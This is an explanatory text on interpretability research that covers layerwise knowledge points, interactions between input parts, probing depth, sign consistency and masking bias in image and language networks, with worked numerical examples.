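The class is easier to read from some layers of an image classifier than from others. No layer can add information about the class that the input lacked, so a feature "begins" to identify the class at the layer where a readout starts to succeed, and that layer depends on the readout used. A linear probe on a whole layer doesn't show which part of an image supplies the evidence. In *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, Li, Wang and Zhang (2021) developed a readout that examines each region separately.

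### Turning image regions into directions

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions with K activations at each. The K activations at one position form a regional feature, a vector that mainly describes one part of the image. Li and colleagues shrank the grid of every layer they studied to match the last convolutional layer's, so that each layer had the same number of regional features. In VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, this gave 14 × 14 = 196 regions per image.

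They then multiplied each regional feature f by a matrix Λ, fitted separately for each layer, to get a vector h of three numbers. Each class has its own direction in this three-dimensional space. The direction of h indicates which class the region is evidence for, and its length indicates how important the region is.

The fitting has two stages. The first stage uses the activations just before the network's last layer, which describe the whole image. It projects them into three dimensions so that class probabilities calculated from the projection match the network's own probabilities as closely as possible. This also fixes the class directions. The second stage fits Λ with two objectives:

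- The similarity between two images, calculated from their regions, should match the similarity between the network's outputs for those images. The calculation pairs each region with the most similar region in the other image and weights it by its estimated importance.
- The regions of an image, again weighted by importance, should point in roughly the same direction as the projection of the whole image.

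Both objectives refer to the network's outputs and not to the correct labels, so a region can end up pointing to the wrong class.

The probability that a region assigns to class c is

p(y = c | h) = π_c · exp[κ(‖h‖) · cos(h, μ_c)] / Σ_c′ π_c′ · exp[κ(‖h‖) · cos(h, μ_c′)]

Here y is the class, h is the projected regional feature and ‖h‖ is its length. The prior π_c is the probability of class c before looking at the region. The vector μ_c is the mean direction of class c, and cos(h, μ_c) is 1 if h points the same way, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The sum in the denominator runs over all classes c′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The concentration κ measures how tightly directions cluster around the class mean. The formula comes from a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are the equivalent of bell curves for directions on a sphere.

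The ordinary von Mises–Fisher distribution doesn't account for vector length. Li and colleagues made κ increase with length because noise of a given size can change a short vector's direction a lot but hardly changes a long one's. To find κ for a given length, they simulated 10,000 noisy vectors and calculated R, the length of the average of their directions. R is close to 1 if the directions agree and close to 0 if they are scattered. In three dimensions, κ = R(3 − R²)/(1 − R²), so an R of 0.5 gives a κ of about 1.8 and an R of 0.9 gives about 10.4.

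Suppose there are ten equally likely classes, and a region has a cosine of 0.9 with "cat", 0.6 with "dog" and 0 with the other eight. If κ is 2, the probability of "cat" is e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1.2 + 8) = 0.35. If the vector points the same way but is long enough for κ to be 5, the probability is 0.76.

### Knowledge points and the reliable ratio

A regional feature is a knowledge point if its highest class probability exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.4. Their experiments used ten classes, so a region with no information would give each class a probability of about 0.1. They chose 0.4 as a compromise because a higher threshold would leave few knowledge points and a lower one would include many weak ones. In the example above, the region is a knowledge point only when κ is 5.

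A knowledge point is reliable if its most probable class is the true class of the image. The reliable ratio is the fraction of all knowledge points that are reliable. The table below uses invented values to show the most probable class and its probability at two layers for six regions of a photograph of a cat.

| Region | Low layer | High layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | dog, 0.42 | cat, 0.81 |
| Eye | cat, 0.45 | cat, 0.77 |
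| Whiskers | cat, 0.22 | cat, 0.58 |
| Fur on the back | dog, 0.41 | dog, 0.52 |
| Desk | desk, 0.43 | desk, 0.31 |
| Wall | bus, 0.15 | bus, 0.14 |
| Knowledge points | 4 | 4 |
| Reliable points | 1 | 3 |
| Reliable ratio | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both layers have four knowledge points, but the ratio is three times as high in the high layer. The whiskers indicate "cat" at both layers but count only at the high layer, because the probability of "cat" exceeds 0.4 only there.

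Because length affects the probabilities, a layer with longer vectors would have more knowledge points for that reason alone. Li and colleagues therefore rescaled the vectors in every layer to the same average length as those in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. But rescaling also lengthens the vectors in a layer where nearly all regions are weak, so the number of knowledge points partly reflects how regions compare with others in the same layer.

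### The same regions at different depths

Li and colleagues studied VGG-16, ResNet-34 and MobileNet-V2 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. They also studied ResNet-50 on objects from the COCO 2014 dataset and ResNet-34 on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011. They randomly chose ten classes from each dataset.

To check the projection, Li and colleagues compared the length of each whole-image vector with the uncertainty of the network's output. The correlation was between −0.84 and −0.95, so longer vectors went with more confident answers. Principal component analysis, a standard projection method, gave −0.56 to −0.81. This advantage is unsurprising because they fitted their projection to the network's outputs, which principal component analysis doesn't use. In a more independent check, they compared the estimated importance of regions with their Shapley values,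 which measure how much each region contributes to the output. The two maps looked similar.

Li and colleagues took regions that were reliable knowledge points in conv5_3 of VGG-16 and examined the same positions in earlier layers. The regions did not distinguish the classes in low layers but did in high ones. Part of this contrast comes from the selection, because regions chosen for doing well at conv5_3 should do worse in almost any other layer. The reliable ratio avoids this problem because it uses each layer's own knowledge points. It was higher in conv5_3 than in conv3_3, six convolutional layers earlier, and ResNet-34 showed a similar increase with depth. Knowledge points in high layers also fell on the foreground object more often.

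A grid position covers a larger part of the image at deeper layers because each convolution combines neighbouring positions. A regional feature in conv5_3 can draw on much more of the image than one in conv3_3, so some of the improvement may come from including more of the cat rather than from describing its ear better.

Li and colleagues also used knowledge points to study distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate the features of a "teacher". One VGG-16 student imitated the teacher's conv5_3 layer, and another the teacher's second-to-last fully connected layer. The students usually had fewer reliable knowledge points than the teacher, and the student that imitated the fully connected layer had far fewer than the one that imitated conv5_3. Evidently, a student trained to match its teacher at one layer does not necessarily learn the same regional features at another.

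In a further experiment, the researchers changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range to make VGG-16 misclassify images. The length and direction of regional features changed mostly in high layers. Most regions that strongly supported the wrong class after the attack had not strongly supported the right class before it. Some regions switched directly from supporting "dog" to supporting "cat", while others lost their evidence for "dog" first. A tiny change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the network, so the concentration of changes in high layers doesn't mean that the attack acts on those layers directly.

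### Limits of counting regions

Li and colleagues fitted the three-dimensional vectors to imitate the network's behaviour, and the vectors are not part of the network. A knowledge point therefore shows that a region's activations can be mapped to a class direction, not that the network uses them this way. Applying the procedure to a network with random weights would show how many knowledge points the fitting can produce by itself.

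The method also treats regions as independent evidence. Neighbouring regions may respond to the same eye and still count as two knowledge points. Two regions may also identify a class only in combination, in which case the method might count neither.

Finally, reliability is judged for a feature on one sample at a time. A direction in activation space that responds to grass and always pushes the classification toward "dog" would give reliable knowledge points in photographs of dogs and unreliable ones in photographs of cats, even though its effect never changes. A high reliable ratio therefore doesn't show that any feature acts consistently across samples.

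### Interactions that later layers drop

Interactions can capture evidence that exists only in a combination of regions. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions from layer to layer. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer and calculated the log-odds it gave the true class while masking different parts of the input. From these log-odds they calculated that layer's interactions, using the same kind of sums and differences as in the "green hand" example, and compared them with those in the network's final output.

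Completeness is the share of the final interaction strength already present at a layer. Redundancy is the share of the layer's interaction strength missing from the final output. Suppose a layer has an eye–nose interaction of 2 and an ear–wall interaction of 1, while the final output has an eye–nose interaction of 3 and an eye–mouth interaction of 1. The shared strength is the smaller eye–nose value, 2, so completeness is 2/(3 + 1) = 0.50 and redundancy is 1/(2 + 1) = 0.33. If the eye–nose interaction had opposite signs at the layer and in the final output, the shared strength would be zero.

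Cheng and colleagues tested small image networks on handwritten digits and photographs, and versions of the language model BERT on the sentiment of film reviews. In most of these networks, completeness began to rise in early layers, while redundancy rose and then fell. So the early and middle layers contained most of the interactions in the final output, along with many that were absent from it, and later layers mainly removed the extra ones. The ear–wall interaction in the example would be a transient feature. But for interactions among many input parts, completeness stayed low even in late layers.

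These measurements describe the linear classifier fitted to each layer as well as the layer itself. An interaction might disappear from one layer to the next because the new classifier has a better way to separate the classes, even though the combination is still present in the activations.

### Corners, edges and contrast

A feature that fades in later layers may still be needed. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured how much information individual units in VGG-16 carry about simple visual properties, and compared the results with recordings from the visual cortex of rats. They sampled 250 units from each convolutional layer and recorded their activations on 1,500 photographs. For each unit, they calculated the mutual information between its activation and a property of the part of the image it receives, then divided it by the property's entropy. The result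 ranges from 0, when the activation carries no information about the property, to 1, when it determines the property.

| Property | Where information is highest in the trained network | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | The start of the network | Falls steadily |
| Contrast | Third convolutional layer | Falls sharply |
| Orientation of the main edge | Fifth convolutional layer | Falls sharply |
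| Corner (orientations of the two main edges) | Fifth convolutional layer | Levels off in the middle layers, then falls |
| Image class | The final, fully connected layers | |

Information about class stayed low and flat through about half the network, rose in the last convolutional layers, and then jumped in the fully connected ones. Information about corners peaked well before individual units carried much information about class.

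To test whether the architecture caused part of the decline, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast kept increasing through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer. Training the later layers therefore caused the early loss of contrast information. The evidence for corners is less direct, but an untrained VGG-16 did not show the same rise and fall.

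A layer may still carry information about a corner's orientation even if its average unit reveals less about it. The information could be spread over many units that each reveal little alone. The definition of the property also changes with depth, because the two main edges in a small patch differ from those in nearly the whole photograph.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured information loss using all of a layer's output channels together. In nine image networks, they fitted a linear map to reconstruct the patch entering a convolution from the activations leaving it, and calculated the share of the patch's variance that the reconstruction captured. Excluding convolutions that cover a single position, the share fell in seven of the networks from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last.

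But the number of output channels explained the loss better than depth did. Layers with enough channels to represent the variation in their input recovered nearly all of it, however deep they were. The difference between trained and random weights also varied across architectures. Much of the general loss of detail thus depends on the shape of the layers, whereas the hybrid experiment shows that training removed a specific property from one network. The patch-by-patch method may also overstate what disappears, since neighbouring patches overlap and detail lost from one may be preserved in another.

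A layer can lose information without becoming worse at classification. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, argue that discarding irrelevant input may make features more robust to noise. They found that two VGG networks trained on birds used more of the background than the older AlexNet in low layers, but concentrated more on the bird in high layers. They also distinguish using a pixel from preserving its value. If a feature is the sum of all pixels, every pixel affects it, but no pixel's value can be recovered from the sum.

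### Why a low early score doesn't make a feature useless

An early feature can carry no information about the class by itself and still be necessary for determining it. Let u be 1 if there is a stripe on the left of an image and 0 otherwise, and define v the same way for the right. Each stripe is present in half the images, independently of the other. The class y is 1 if exactly one stripe is present. A probe on u or v alone is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and the best linear classifier on both is right only 75% of the time.

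Suppose the next layer computes p = max(0, u − v) and q = max(0, v − u). The sum p + q equals y on every image, so a linear probe on this layer reaches 100% accuracy. If an experimenter sets u to zero, p is always 0 and q equals v, so accuracy falls to 50%. The early feature u is therefore necessary for the classification, even though its own readout score is no better than chance.

Something similar may happen in VGG-16. Muratore and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of sampled units at each layer. For about half the network's depth, the classifiers were hardly more accurate on the trained network than on one with random weights, even though the trained units had already become much more informative about edges and corners. Someone who measured only class accuracy could have concluded that training had achieved little in those layers. Muratore and colleagues suggest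 that the network needs contrast to build edges, edges to build corners, and corners to build shapes, after which the simpler features may become useless or even harmful.

The measurements are consistent with the class depending on the corner-sensitive units, but they don't test this directly. VGG-16 is a single chain of layers, so its last layers receive all their input through the fifth convolutional layer, but they may not use those particular units to identify the class. A direct test would disable the units and check whether later features for the class become weaker.

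### When the best layer comes before the last

In a network trained on a single classification task, the class is usually easiest to read near the end, as Alain and Bengio found with their probes. For other networks or other classes, the best layer may come much earlier. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) applied vision transformers to 128 datasets of measurements over time and got the highest accuracy from layers between 40% and 70% of the way through the networks. For the image–text model CLIP, the best layer was the 14th of 33.

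*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) found an even clearer rise and fall. Probes for identifying which of 57 speech sounds the model was processing scored highest at layer 11, but only slightly above a shuffled-label control at layer 48, the final layer. The identity of a speech sound is thus a transient feature of this model, at least as measured by a linear probe.

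The peak of such a curve can be misleading when neighbouring layers have nearly equal scores. The audio study therefore also reports the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak, and the unbroken range of layers that reach at least 95% of the peak score. Suppose layers 9, 10 and 11 score 0.79, 0.815 and 0.82, with a standard error of 0.01. Layer 11 is the peak, layer 10 is the earliest within one standard error, and all three are within the 95% range.

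The best layer also depends on the data. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, probed a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs. The final layers were best for reading a new dataset's classes after the model had been trained further on that dataset. Without further training, the final layers did worse the more the new images seemed to differ from the pretraining images, and intermediate layers did better.

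A transformer layer also contains several steps, and the choice of step can matter as much as depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared eight steps per layer in 15 vision models on 18 datasets. The best place to probe was most often an activation step inside the final layer, not the layer's output. In the earlier study of a single transformer, accuracy at that same step dropped steeply in the final layers on the most unfamiliar images. Part of the disagreement may arise because one study probed a special summary vector and the other probed an average over image patches. The larger study picked the best locations using test accuracy, so its gains over the final output are upper limits.

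Fitting a new probe to every layer can also find the class in a form that the rest of the network does not use. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) avoids this by applying the network's own final classifier to the summary vector at each layer and recording the first layer where the correct class ranks highest. This technique, called the logit lens, can miss a class that is present in a format the final classifier cannot read. If a fitted probe succeeds at layer 6 but the final classifier succeeds only at layer 10, the layers in between may have converted the class into a readable format. The first success can also be temporary, as when the correct class leads at layer 6, falls behind at layer 7 and leads again from layer 10.

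## Does the feature push the decision the same way on every sample?

A feature can support the right class on one image and the wrong class on the next. Li and Zhang devised a test of this for interactions between parts of the input. Earlier researchers had shown how to write a network's score on any input as a sum of interaction effects, and had called each interaction a concept learned by the network. Li and Zhang pointed out that the sum might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the score. They argued that if interactions are real concepts, a few of them should explain the score on each sample. The same interactions should also recur on other samples and in other networks trained for the same task, and each should usually push the score in the same direction on samples of the same class.

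### Masking and the interaction effect

To compute interactions, an experimenter divides an input into n parts, such as the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. Masking a part means replacing it with a fixed baseline value. For photographs and tables of measurements, Li and Zhang used the average over all samples. For handwritten digits they used zero, and for 3D objects described as sets of points they used the centre of the object. Their class score is the log-odds of the correct class. Let v(T) be this score when only the parts in T are visible. The effect of the interaction among a set of parts S is then

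I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The score for T is added if T leaves out an even number of S's parts and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number. Every part outside S stays masked.

Suppose the score is 0 with no part visible, 1 with only part 1, 1 with only part 2 and 5 with both. Then I = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. This is also the difference between how much part 2 raises the score when part 1 is visible (4) and when part 1 is masked (1). Each part alone raises the score by 1, and adding I gives 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, the score with both parts visible.

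*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the score on any masked version of an input equals the score with everything masked plus the effects of all interactions among the visible parts. This rule holds for any set of scores. If someone assigned a random number to each of the 512 masked versions of a nine-part input, the interactions would still reproduce every number exactly, so an exact match is not evidence that the network has learned concepts. It would be more surprising if a few interactions accounted for most of the score, or if the same few did so on many inputs.

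It can help to look at combinations of words, because a word may affect the classification differently alone than alongside another word. Li and Zhang computed interactions between words in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In "It is not too fast and not too slow", "too" by itself lowered the positive score by 3.33, while the two pairs of "not" and "too" raised it by 6.49 and 4.87.

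### Frequency, sign consistency and coverage

Most of the possible interactions in an input have almost no effect, so Li and Zhang count only the salient ones. An interaction is salient on a sample if the size of its effect exceeds 5% of the largest effect on that sample. Take m samples from one class. Let m⁺ be the number on which the interaction is salient and raises the class score, and m⁻ the number on which it is salient and lowers the score. Then

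- the frequency is α = (m⁺ + m⁻)/m
- the sign consistency is β = max(m⁺, m⁻)/(m⁺ + m⁻)

Li and Zhang call β "discrimination power". To summarise a whole network, they average β over all interactions, weighted by α. Here is an invented example with ten samples and three interactions.

| Interaction | Raises the score | Lowers the score | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 samples | 1 sample | 1.0 | 0.90 |
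| B | 3 samples | 2 samples | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 sample | 0 samples | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The weighted mean is (1.0 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1.00)/1.6 = 0.81. A simpler way to get it is to count the salient occurrences. Of the 16, 13 have the more common sign for their interaction. The mean is high even though B's signs are close to an even split. C has a perfect β but no noticeable effect on nine samples out of ten, so a high β supports a claim about most of the class only if α is also high.

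A consistent effect can also be negative. For motorbikes, Li and Zhang found that the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score on all five examples they displayed, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. Both patterns would give a high β.

Dictionary coverage measures how much samples share the same interactions. Li and Zhang count how often each interaction is salient and put the k most frequent into a dictionary. Coverage is the share of a sample's salient interactions that the dictionary contains, averaged over samples. If the dictionary is {A, B}, a sample with salient interactions A, B, D and E has a coverage of 2/4, and a sample with A, B and F has 2/3, for an average of 0.58. Coverage does not depend on an interaction's sign. An interaction that raised the score on half the samples and lowered it on the other half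 would still count as shared, so the test also needs β.

### Results on tables, photographs and 3D objects

Li and Zhang tested networks on six tasks. All the networks were accurate, so the results describe successful training.

| Dataset | Task | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Whether X has won a finished game | Two fully connected networks | 100% |
| Wifi | Indoor location, from signal strengths | Two fully connected networks | 97.75% |
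| MNIST-3 | Handwritten 3 or another digit | LeNet, three ResNets, two VGGs | 99.99–100% |
| CelebA-eyeglasses | Face with or without glasses | AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-13 | 99.53–99.66% |
| CUB-binary | Bird or background | AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 95.67–96.43% |
| ShapeNet | Type of 3D object | PointNet, PointNet++ | 97.36–98.64% |

To compare an interaction across samples, the experimenter has to know which parts correspond. Li and Zhang therefore marked matching parts by hand on 100 motorbikes (nine parts each), 50 faces (nine each), 20 birds (eight each) and 100 images of the digit 3. The parts covered only the foreground object. For the photographs, they repeated the calculation with the background faded to different degrees, from fully masked to intact, and averaged the results.

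A sample typically had 20 to 80 salient interactions, or about 4% to 16% of the 512 sets that nine parts can form. These numbers depend on the threshold, which is relative to the largest effect on the sample. If the largest effect is 10, an effect of 0.5 counts as negligible, but several hundred such effects could still matter when added together.

To measure coverage, Li and Zhang raised the salience threshold from 5% to 10% of the largest effect. At 10%, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60–80% of the salient ones. At 5%, dictionaries needed 40 to 150 interactions for the same coverage. By comparison, 100 sets drawn at random from 512 would cover about 20% on average. A stricter comparison would use random sets of the same sizes as those in the dictionary, because pairs, for example, might be salient more often than larger sets in any network.

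The weighted mean of β was usually above 0.8, meaning that on average more than four in five salient occurrences of an interaction had its more common sign.

Hand-marked parts might have made the interactions look tidier than they are. Li and Zhang checked this on the face networks by letting an algorithm divide each image into patches of similar pixels. The interactions were still sparse, and some of the salient ones joined patches that formed half a face or a pair of eyes. However, they checked only sparsity and a selection of examples, and didn't report β for the automatic patches.

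### Noisy labels, noisy inputs and a colour shortcut

A useful test should give worse scores when there is little consistent to learn. Li and Zhang trained five-layer networks on the wifi data, giving random labels to a larger share of the training samples each time. As the share grew, a dictionary of a given size covered fewer of the network's salient interactions, and the mean β fell. They attribute this to memorisation. A network can fit a wrong label only by storing something specific to that sample, and there is no reason for what it stores to apply to other samples.

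In a second experiment, Li and Zhang kept the labels unchanged and added noise to the inputs, replacing each training input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Coverage was again usually low for networks trained on noisy inputs, and β declined as δ rose. They suggest that a very difficult task would have the same effect, because difficult data and noisy data are essentially the same to the network. Both experiments used one small dataset and one type of network, so they show that the measures can detect a failure to learn common features, but not how sensitive the measures are on other datasets or types of network.

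The colour experiment, in which all the bird images were blue and all the background images were red, produced a different kind of failure. Li and Zhang measured κ, the share of the total salient effect that comes from interactions among several parts. If single parts contribute effects with a total size of 6 and combinations contribute 2, κ is 2/(6 + 2) = 0.25. Networks trained on the recoloured images usually had a low κ, meaning that they needed few combinations of parts. They reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 96% on the original photographs.

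Sign consistency alone would not reveal this shortcut, because a blue wing could raise the score for "bird" on every recoloured bird, which would give it a β of 1. The shortcut does lower κ, but a low κ is a warning sign only if the task should require combinations, since some tasks have simple solutions.

### What random signs would score

With few samples, β averages well above its minimum of 0.5 even when the signs are random. With one sample, β is always 1. With five samples, random signs split 5–0 with probability 2/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 3–2 with probability 20/32, so the average β is (2 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6)/32 = 0.69.

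A sign test gives the p-value of an observed split, which is the probability that random signs would split at least as unevenly in either direction. For a split of 9 to 1, the p-value is 2 × (10 + 1)/2¹⁰, or about 0.02. The next table shows how much the interpretation of the same β changes with the number of samples.

| Samples on which the interaction is salient | Average β with random signs | p-value when β is 0.8 |
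|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.00002 |

Five samples are too few to reach significance at the usual 5% level, since even perfect agreement gives a p-value of 0.06. Testing all 512 interactions requires a stricter cutoff, for the same reason that searching thousands of latents does. The samples must also be independent, because ten near-identical photographs of one motorbike provide little more evidence than one.

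Weighting by frequency reduces the influence of rare interactions on the mean, but it doesn't remove their upward bias. In a set of 20 images, the number of birds Li and Zhang annotated, an interaction with a frequency of 0.2 or less is salient on at most four images, where random signs would give an average β between 0.69 and 1. Li and Zhang plot β separately for different ranges of frequency, which helps, but they don't compare it with random signs. This would take little computation. An experimenter could keep every salient occurrence, assign its sign by a coin flip, recompute the weighted mean and repeat this a thousand times. A mean of 0.8 would be much stronger evidence of a consistent sign if the coin flips gave 0.58 than if they gave 0.75.

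### What a consistent sign can hide

Even when β is 1 on a large sample, a negative interaction is not necessarily evidence against the class. Suppose a face classifier's score is 0 with both eyes masked and 2 with either or both eyes visible. The interaction between the eyes is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. Each eye supports "face", and the interaction is negative only because the second eye adds nothing to the first. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when a model described a picture of a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball had positive interactions with each other, while different parts of the dog had negative ones.

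Researchers can describe such cases more simply with OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of the parts is visible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that these are ordinary interactions with the masked and visible states swapped. In the example, one OR effect of 2 replaces three ordinary effects of 2, 2 and −2. Li and Zhang used OR interactions to get sparser results. The choice of decomposition can therefore change which interactions there are to test and what signs they have. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), a revised extraction method produced interactions that were sparser and generalised better than those from the original formula.

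The rest of the input can also reverse an interaction's contribution without affecting its β. If parts 1 and 2 have an interaction of +3 on every sample, and parts 1, 2 and 3 have an interaction of −5, both signs are perfectly consistent. But when part 3 is visible, the joint contribution of parts 1 and 2 is 3 − 5 = −2. Their joint contribution is +3 only when everything else is masked, and the network doesn't normally receive such inputs.

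Some consistency follows directly from the formula. With a fixed baseline, I(S) depends only on the contents of the parts in S. For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang examined only boards on which X had won with the middle row. The three squares in that row are identical on every board, and the formula masks all the other squares with the same averages. Without the OR refinement, any interaction among those three squares must have the same value on every board, so its β is 1 whatever the network has learned. Photographs provide a real test because eyes and wheels look different from one picture to the next.

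The size of the effects also matters, but β ignores it once an effect passes the salience threshold. If an interaction has an effect of +0.3 on nine samples and −6 on the tenth, and all ten effects are salient, its β is 0.9 even though its average effect is −0.33, the opposite of its majority direction. One remedy is to divide the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 when all the effects have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. In this example it is 3.3/8.7 ≈ 0.38.

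Finally, β is calculated within one class, so it can't show that an interaction helps distinguish that class from another. An interaction that adds 2 to the "cat" score on every photograph of a cat has a β of 1, but if it also adds 2 to the "cat" score on every photograph of a dog, it doesn't help tell the two apart. The experimenter would need to measure the same interaction, on the same class score, in samples of both classes. That is possible for cats and dogs, which have corresponding parts, but harder for the bird task, because a patch of background has no head or wing to mask.

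### When masking creates the effect

All these measurements rely on the network's response to inputs with missing parts, and the response depends on what fills the gap. Take a network whose score is the product of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with baselines b₁ and b₂. The interaction works out as

I = x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, a baseline of zero gives an interaction of 12. If the experimenter instead uses the averages over all samples, and these are 5 and 2, the interaction is (−2) × 2 = −4. The choice of baseline can also change β greatly, even though the network stays the same. Suppose both inputs are always positive and vary independently and symmetrically around their averages. Masking with zero makes every interaction positive, so β is 1, while masking with the averages makes about half of them negative, so β is close to 0.5.

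Masking can also produce inputs unlike any the network saw in training. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan but classified the scan as healthy when they masked irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across scans, masking systematically shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the experimenters avoided masking the central patches, which were most likely to contain the tumour.

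Sridhar and colleagues measure this missingness bias by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often the network predicts each class on masked inputs and on clean ones. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a network predicts "healthy" for 50% of clean scans but 90% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

A systematic bias is a problem for the sign test because it can produce consistent signs. Suppose two parts each add 1 to the score and do not interact, so the four scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If masking lowers the score by an extra point per masked part, the scores become −2, 0, 0 and 2. The interaction is still 2 − 0 − 0 − 2 = 0, because a fixed reduction per part cancels in the formula. Now suppose masking lowers the score by 3 points, but only when both parts are missing. The scores are −3, 1, 1 and 2, and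 the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. If the same thing happens on every sample, the spurious interaction has a β of 1. More samples would not reveal the mistake, but a different baseline might.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear function, Wz + b, to its output scores z. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the clean one. The bias varies with the share of the input that is masked, so fitting a separate correction for each share reduced the bias further. This variation matters for interactions, which compare inputs with different numbers of masked parts.

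MCal reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, but Sridhar and colleagues tested whether it improves explanations using two methods that score one part at a time, and did not test it on interactions. MCal also adjusts the network's output towards its prediction on the clean input, even when the mask hides the tumour, and interactions computed from corrected scores would describe the network and the correction together. Replacing missing parts with realistic content instead can introduce new artefacts, and retraining on masked inputs produces a different network from the one under study.

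Ren, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the network behaves reasonably on masked inputs. They prove that interactions must be sparse if the network has no interactions above a certain number of parts, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence doesn't drop too sharply under masking. They consider these conditions common but admit that interactions among many parts occur in special cases. The tumour classifier's behaviour suggests that the conditions on masking can also fail.

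The proof covers sparsity but not signs. Ren and colleagues cite Li and Zhang's experiments for the claim that samples share interactions. Li and Zhang acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof that networks learn shared, consistent interactions, and that such a proof may not exist. They also write that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network.

### Inputs with more than ten parts

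The exact calculation requires the network's score on all 2ⁿ masked versions of each sample, where n is the number of parts. Nine parts give 512 versions, 20 give about a million and 100 give about 10³⁰. This is why Li and Zhang used so few parts, and later studies of this kind have kept to similar numbers. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) used ten randomly chosen patches or ten meaningful words per sample. It aimed to measure the average strength of interactions of each size. Random parts are adequate for that, but they can't be used to calculate β, because the third patch in one image has no counterpart in the next.

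Larger interactions are also harder to measure accurately. The formula for a set of |S| parts adds and subtracts 2^|S| scores, and their errors accumulate. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total error is 0.2 for a pair and 3.2 for a set of ten, which could easily flip the interaction's sign. Li and Zhang saw something similar when they altered images of digits to mislead a VGG-16 network, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. The sensitivity of interactions to this attack rose from 0.81 for single parts to 2.45 for sets of three and 14.89 for sets of six. Some of that increase may come from the arithmetic and some from what the network learned.

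SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, extends the search from about 20 parts to about 1,000. It uses a Fourier transform, which describes the same scores with different coefficients. The coefficient for a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S)

where the sum now runs over all 2ⁿ sets S of visible parts, and S ∩ T contains the parts that S and T share. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 5, the coefficients are 1.75 for the empty set, −1.25 for each part and 0.75 for the pair. Small errors in the scores stay small in these coefficients, whereas the formula for I(S) can amplify them.

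Computing every F(T) directly would still take 2ⁿ scores. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. It has three steps.

1. Choose masks in a structured pattern, so that the resulting scores reveal sums over groups of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them.
2. Shift the masks in a planned way and run the network again. Each shift either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which parts belong to its set. The sequence of flips identifies the set. An error-correcting code of the kind used in communications makes the identification robust to noise.
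3. Subtract the coefficients found so far and repeat, until no more emerge.

On long texts, SPEX predicted a language model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. But it can fail if many coefficients are large, and it requires many runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts.

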